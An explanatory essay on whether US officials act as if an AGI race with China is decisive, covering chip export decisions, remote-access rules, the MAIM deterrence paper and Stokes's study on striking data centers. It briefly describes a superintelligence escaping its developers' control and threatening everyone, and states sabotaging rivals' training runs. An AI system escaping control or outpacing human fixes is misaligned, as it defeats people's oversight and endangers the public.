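Officials mostly don't act as if losing would justify war. In 2025 Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that would help it in a race to AGI, largely for commercial and diplomatic reasons, though his administration withheld the best ones and tightened a related rule in November 2026. Serious discussion of force has come from outside government. Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, co-wrote a 2025 paper predicting that rivals would sabotage an American AGI project. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, who had testified to the USCC two years earlier, wrote that Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centers in some circumstances.

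### What a believer should be willing to pay

If a president believes that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the other, losing would be as bad as losing a war. The president should then be willing to make large sacrifices to prevent it, such as losing exports, entering a trade dispute or even taking some military risk. A president who won't make even a small sacrifice probably doesn't hold the belief very firmly, even after professing it in speeches.

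This test is demanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia could sell China $20 billion worth of chips a year, and that a decisive defeat would cost America one year of economic output, or about $30 trillion. The sales would be worth it only if they raised the chance of defeat by less than 1 in 1,500 (20 billion divided by 30 trillion). A permanent defeat would surely cost more than one year's output, so the threshold would be even lower. A believer could therefore approve the sales only if they thought that the sales hardly help China, or that they help America in some other way.

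Willingness to go to war is a much worse test of whether officials believe AGI would be decisive. A war between two nuclear powers could cost far more than $30 trillion, so a president could be sure that AGI would be decisive and still refuse to bomb anything.

Leaders have held back before from attacking a weapons program that frightened them. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear program. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the program unprovoked, and China tested one the next month. A Chinese bomb worried them, but the likely consequences of an attack deterred them, and they were unsure how much it would achieve.

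Officials in the same government also disagree. A commerce secretary may want exports while the Pentagon wants controls, and the resulting policy may not match what any one official believes. The test works best on a decision that a president makes personally and could easily have made the other way.

Officials may take an action with serious drawbacks even if they don't believe in a decisive race. Chris McGuire worked on the October 2022 chip controls in Joe Biden's White House. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he said that some of his colleagues were certain AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, while he thought it a strong possibility. They all supported the controls because they expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks whether or not AI kept improving this way.

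### Selling chips to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

Trump went further in December, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. The H200 does the basic arithmetic of AI more than six times as fast as the H20. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips.

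Officials explained these decisions mainly in terms of business and bargaining. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the reversal to a deal over magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers were struggling to get from China. In December Trump said the H200 sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, while keeping national security strong.

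Lutnick's point about addiction could also appeal to someone who believes the AI race will be decisive. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets fewer customers and less money to improve its own. China would then depend on a supplier whose sales Washington could block in an emergency.

That reasoning is weaker than it sounds. McGuire pointed out that a cutoff takes a few years to take full effect, because chips already delivered keep working. China was also expanding its own chip factories despite the H200 decision. If AGI is far away, dependence on Nvidia might still slow China down overall. But if AGI is two years away, the extra computing power matters more, and the argument fails in the scenario where someone who believes in the race would need it.

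McGuire estimated that the H200 sales could give China about as much computing power as its own factories produced in a year. American AI companies were short of computing power, so he saw no upside in the sales and called the administration's chip policy "incoherent". He had helped build the policy it replaced, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also didn't think any H200s had reached China by the time of the podcast, so the decision is better evidence of what Trump was willing to allow than of how much he helped China.

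McGuire's host, Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that a lead as short as three to six months mattered so much. He thought that how quickly a country puts AI to use may matter more than who has the best model. McGuire replied that faster adoption couldn't make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months, which he hoped the controls would produce as training needed ever more chips. Neither argument required a lead to be permanent.

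Washington's think tanks disagree about the stakes too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats advanced AI as the real target of the chip controls. It notes that GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips to train and that a future system might take millions. On that view, selling the H200 looks like a serious mistake. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance isn't an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps America secure. Someone who accepts that can treat chip exports as an ordinary policy trade-off.

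### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The Biden administration issued some restrictions on this shortly before it left office. The Trump administration withdrew them and, as of the podcast, had not replaced them. It also chose not to enforce Biden's wider rule on AI data centers around the world. This inaction fits poorly with the view that officials believed in a decisive race, because closing the loophole would have been much cheaper than a war or a trillion-dollar crash program.

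US officials finally acted with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

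If Moonshot is right, the rule could lengthen America's lead more than anything else the administration has done about chips. It will also cost Nvidia and its customers some business. But the administration hadn't applied the same logic to the H200, which a Chinese company could own outright and Washington could never switch off.

| Action | Does it fit a belief in a decisive race? | Does it fit competition for markets? |
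|---|---|---|
| Blocking the H20, April 2025 | Yes | Poorly, since Nvidia lost sales |
| Allowing the H20 and then the H200 | Only if dependence on Nvidia slows China more than the chips help it | Yes |
| Taking a share of the revenue | No | Yes |
| Keeping back the newest chips | Yes | Partly, since it also protects American AI companies from competition |
| Leaving remote access open until late 2026 | No | Yes |
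| Restricting remote access, November 2026 | Yes | Poorly, for the same reason as the H20 ban |

Several of these actions also fit a third view, that China is a military rival whose armed forces shouldn't have the best chips. An official with that view would want the controls but might trade some of them for magnets. This view fits the administration's record better than either column does, because officials kept treating a lead over China as valuable but negotiable.

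The government can act fast and at great expense when it is alarmed. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order led to an 18-day shutdown of Fable 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a flaw in the safeguards, and that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive and a former NSCAI commissioner, told the treasury secretary. Because the order covered all foreigners, it is weak evidence about a race with China. But it suggests that fear of lost revenue was not the only thing holding officials back on chips.

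### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

In March 2025, less than four months after the USCC called for an AGI Manhattan Project, Schmidt published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor that prepares data for training AI. All three took seriously the idea that superintelligence could be decisive, so they thought a national race to build it was a bad idea.

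The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the reasoning. A country that builds superintelligence could use it to threaten its rivals if it keeps control, and if it loses control, the system could threaten everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

The three authors expected those rivals to have several ways to do so. Spies could steal information about the project or quietly spoil a training run. Hackers could attack the data center or its power supply. As a last resort, a government could bomb the building. The authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the other to wreck the attempt. They thought sabotage was easy enough that MAIM "already"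 described the situation.

An American Manhattan Project, announced by Congress and run from huge data centers, would be hard to hide, and China would have good reason to assume the worst about it. Michael Kuiken had defended the USCC's proposal as protection against a Chinese surprise. Schmidt and his coauthors asked what China would do if it feared an American surprise, a question the USCC's commissioners had not addressed.

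"Superintelligence Strategy" still called for America to compete, with more chip manufacturing at home and more military use of AI. It also called for strict control of AI chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists. These recommendations were close to what Schmidt, a coauthor, had recommended at the NSCAI. But since 2021 he had begun to discuss superintelligence openly, and he now thought that a race to monopolize it could lead to an attack.

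He repeated the warning in a TED talk that spring, describing how a country six months behind might try theft, then sabotage, then bombs. In August, though, he and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI. They wrote that nobody knew when it would arrive, and that China was gaining by putting existing AI to use. The two positions are compatible if AGI is unlikely but would have enormous consequences. But the August argument is much closer to Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading technology than to the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

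### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the paper's argument into three claims that lead to two conclusions, and reviews the grounds for them. Separating the claims is useful because a government could fear a rival's superintelligence without attacking, or attack and fail to stop it.

Timing is probably the biggest problem. In the Cold War, each side threatened to respond to a nuclear attack, and radar could show that missiles were coming. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival reaches superintelligence, so it would need to know how close the rival was. If most of the progress came from AI improving AI inside existing data centers, satellites might not detect it. In 1960, American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force at least fivefold, even though missiles are much easier to count than ideas for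 training a model.

Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli intelligence agencies are widely believed to have built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a damaged training run. Delay might be enough if the other side uses the time to negotiate, but otherwise the saboteur has to keep attacking, and each attack will be harder to keep secret.

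Bombing might destroy a data center, but the threat of bombing may not deter the other side, because they may not believe it. American leaders could reasonably doubt that Xi Jinping would risk nuclear war to stop a training run.

Governments that did believe in MAIM might become more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides would expect to win.

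Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilizing measures could turn the urge to sabotage into deterrence. Their point about passivity is a good answer to anyone who thinks the paper itself creates the danger, because if governments would attack anyway, both sides are better off knowing in advance what would provoke an attack.

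This is only a prediction about how governments behave, and events in autumn 2026 were a modest test of it. American companies were talking openly about self-improving AI, and METR had found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Chinese government responded publicly by complaining about export controls and discussing guardrails with Trump. It may have been sabotaging training runs in secret, or it may not have thought American companies were close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk. But a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it, and the Chinese government wasn't making one publicly.

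In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND suggest relying less on threats. They think an all-out race is dangerous when each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their alternative borrows from the Cold War practice of building forces that could survive a first strike. America would make its AI industry and other systems resilient enough to withstand attacks. A government confident that it could survive a rival's AGI would have much less reason to bomb the rival's data centers.

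Resilience's main advantage over both MAIM and a crash program is that it also helps if the rival turns out not to be racing. It may not help much against a superintelligence that can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix old ones. In *Racing toward clarity*, an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

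### Stokes's study

Stokes's 2024 testimony to the USCC was cautious. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), he asked what America and China might do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He assumed this for the sake of the analysis and did not forecast when, or whether, AGI would arrive.

Much of the study is cautious, though. Stokes found that AGI was moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but was not, and might never be, the "North Star" for China's AI community that it was in Silicon Valley. He also wrote that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would first have to use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might not always work.

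He divided the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warned that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. That is a problem for any plan to attack during the second phase, because officials might not know they were in it.

Stokes made nine recommendations. One is an exercise to work out at what point and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others concern tracking progress toward AGI, diplomatic channels with China and programs to cushion AGI's effects on society.

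The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reported the passages that drew the most attention. Stokes thought China might make a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps through its strength in robotics, and reach AGI first or come close. If so, he wrote, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had AGI. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war. At an event that week, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

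Stokes warned that strikes were the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to a translated quotation in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com. He thought sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Wilkins mocked the proposal as bombing the competition "to smithereens" and said Stokes had assumed that AGI was inevitable. But Stokes was describing what officials should study if a particular event happened.

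William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, had a more serious objection. He told the *South China Morning Post* that strikes would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers", and called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centers because of how China might use them in the future. Stokes agreed that strikes risked war, so the two differed mainly on whether Washington should plan for them at all.

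Planning for strikes could be useful because an exercise might show that they wouldn't work, and officials would be better off learning that before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar exercises at RAND, in which participants handle an AGI emergency with a simulated national security adviser. Destroying a data center is possible, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Public talk of strikes also gives China a reason to hide or bury its data centers, which would make its progress harder to follow.

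Stokes's own findings are the best argument against carrying out a strike. If AGI doesn't automatically bring dominance, America would have time to copy the technology or defend against it after China built it. Starting a war with a nuclear power makes sense only if waiting would be worse, and most of his study suggests it wouldn't be.

### What officials have said about force

Serving officials have described the stakes in strong terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump declaring in September 2026 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that America was leading China and would continue to. Jake Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead in chips, and Kuiken had warned of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". In these statements, none of them said that a Chinese AGI would warrant an attack. Stokes, Schmidt and Schmidt's coauthors did discuss attacks, but they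 were all outside government when they wrote.

American presidents do sometimes announce what they would fight to prevent. Presidents of both parties said for years that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Because China does, a president who made a similar threat to it would take a much greater risk, and might have to choose between going to war and publicly backing down.

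Someone in the Pentagon could therefore have a plan despite the official silence. Military staffs prepare for many wars that their leaders don't expect or want, and they would keep a plan like this secret. The silence also doesn't show what a president would do if intelligence agencies reported that China was a month from superintelligence.

The public record is better evidence about deterrence. To deter China from building AGI by threatening to attack, a government would have to tell Chinese leaders about the threat, publicly or privately. There may have been private warnings, but in public the Trump administration was offering China the H200 chip and talking about joint guardrails, which fits poorly with warning Xi that a Chinese AGI could mean war.
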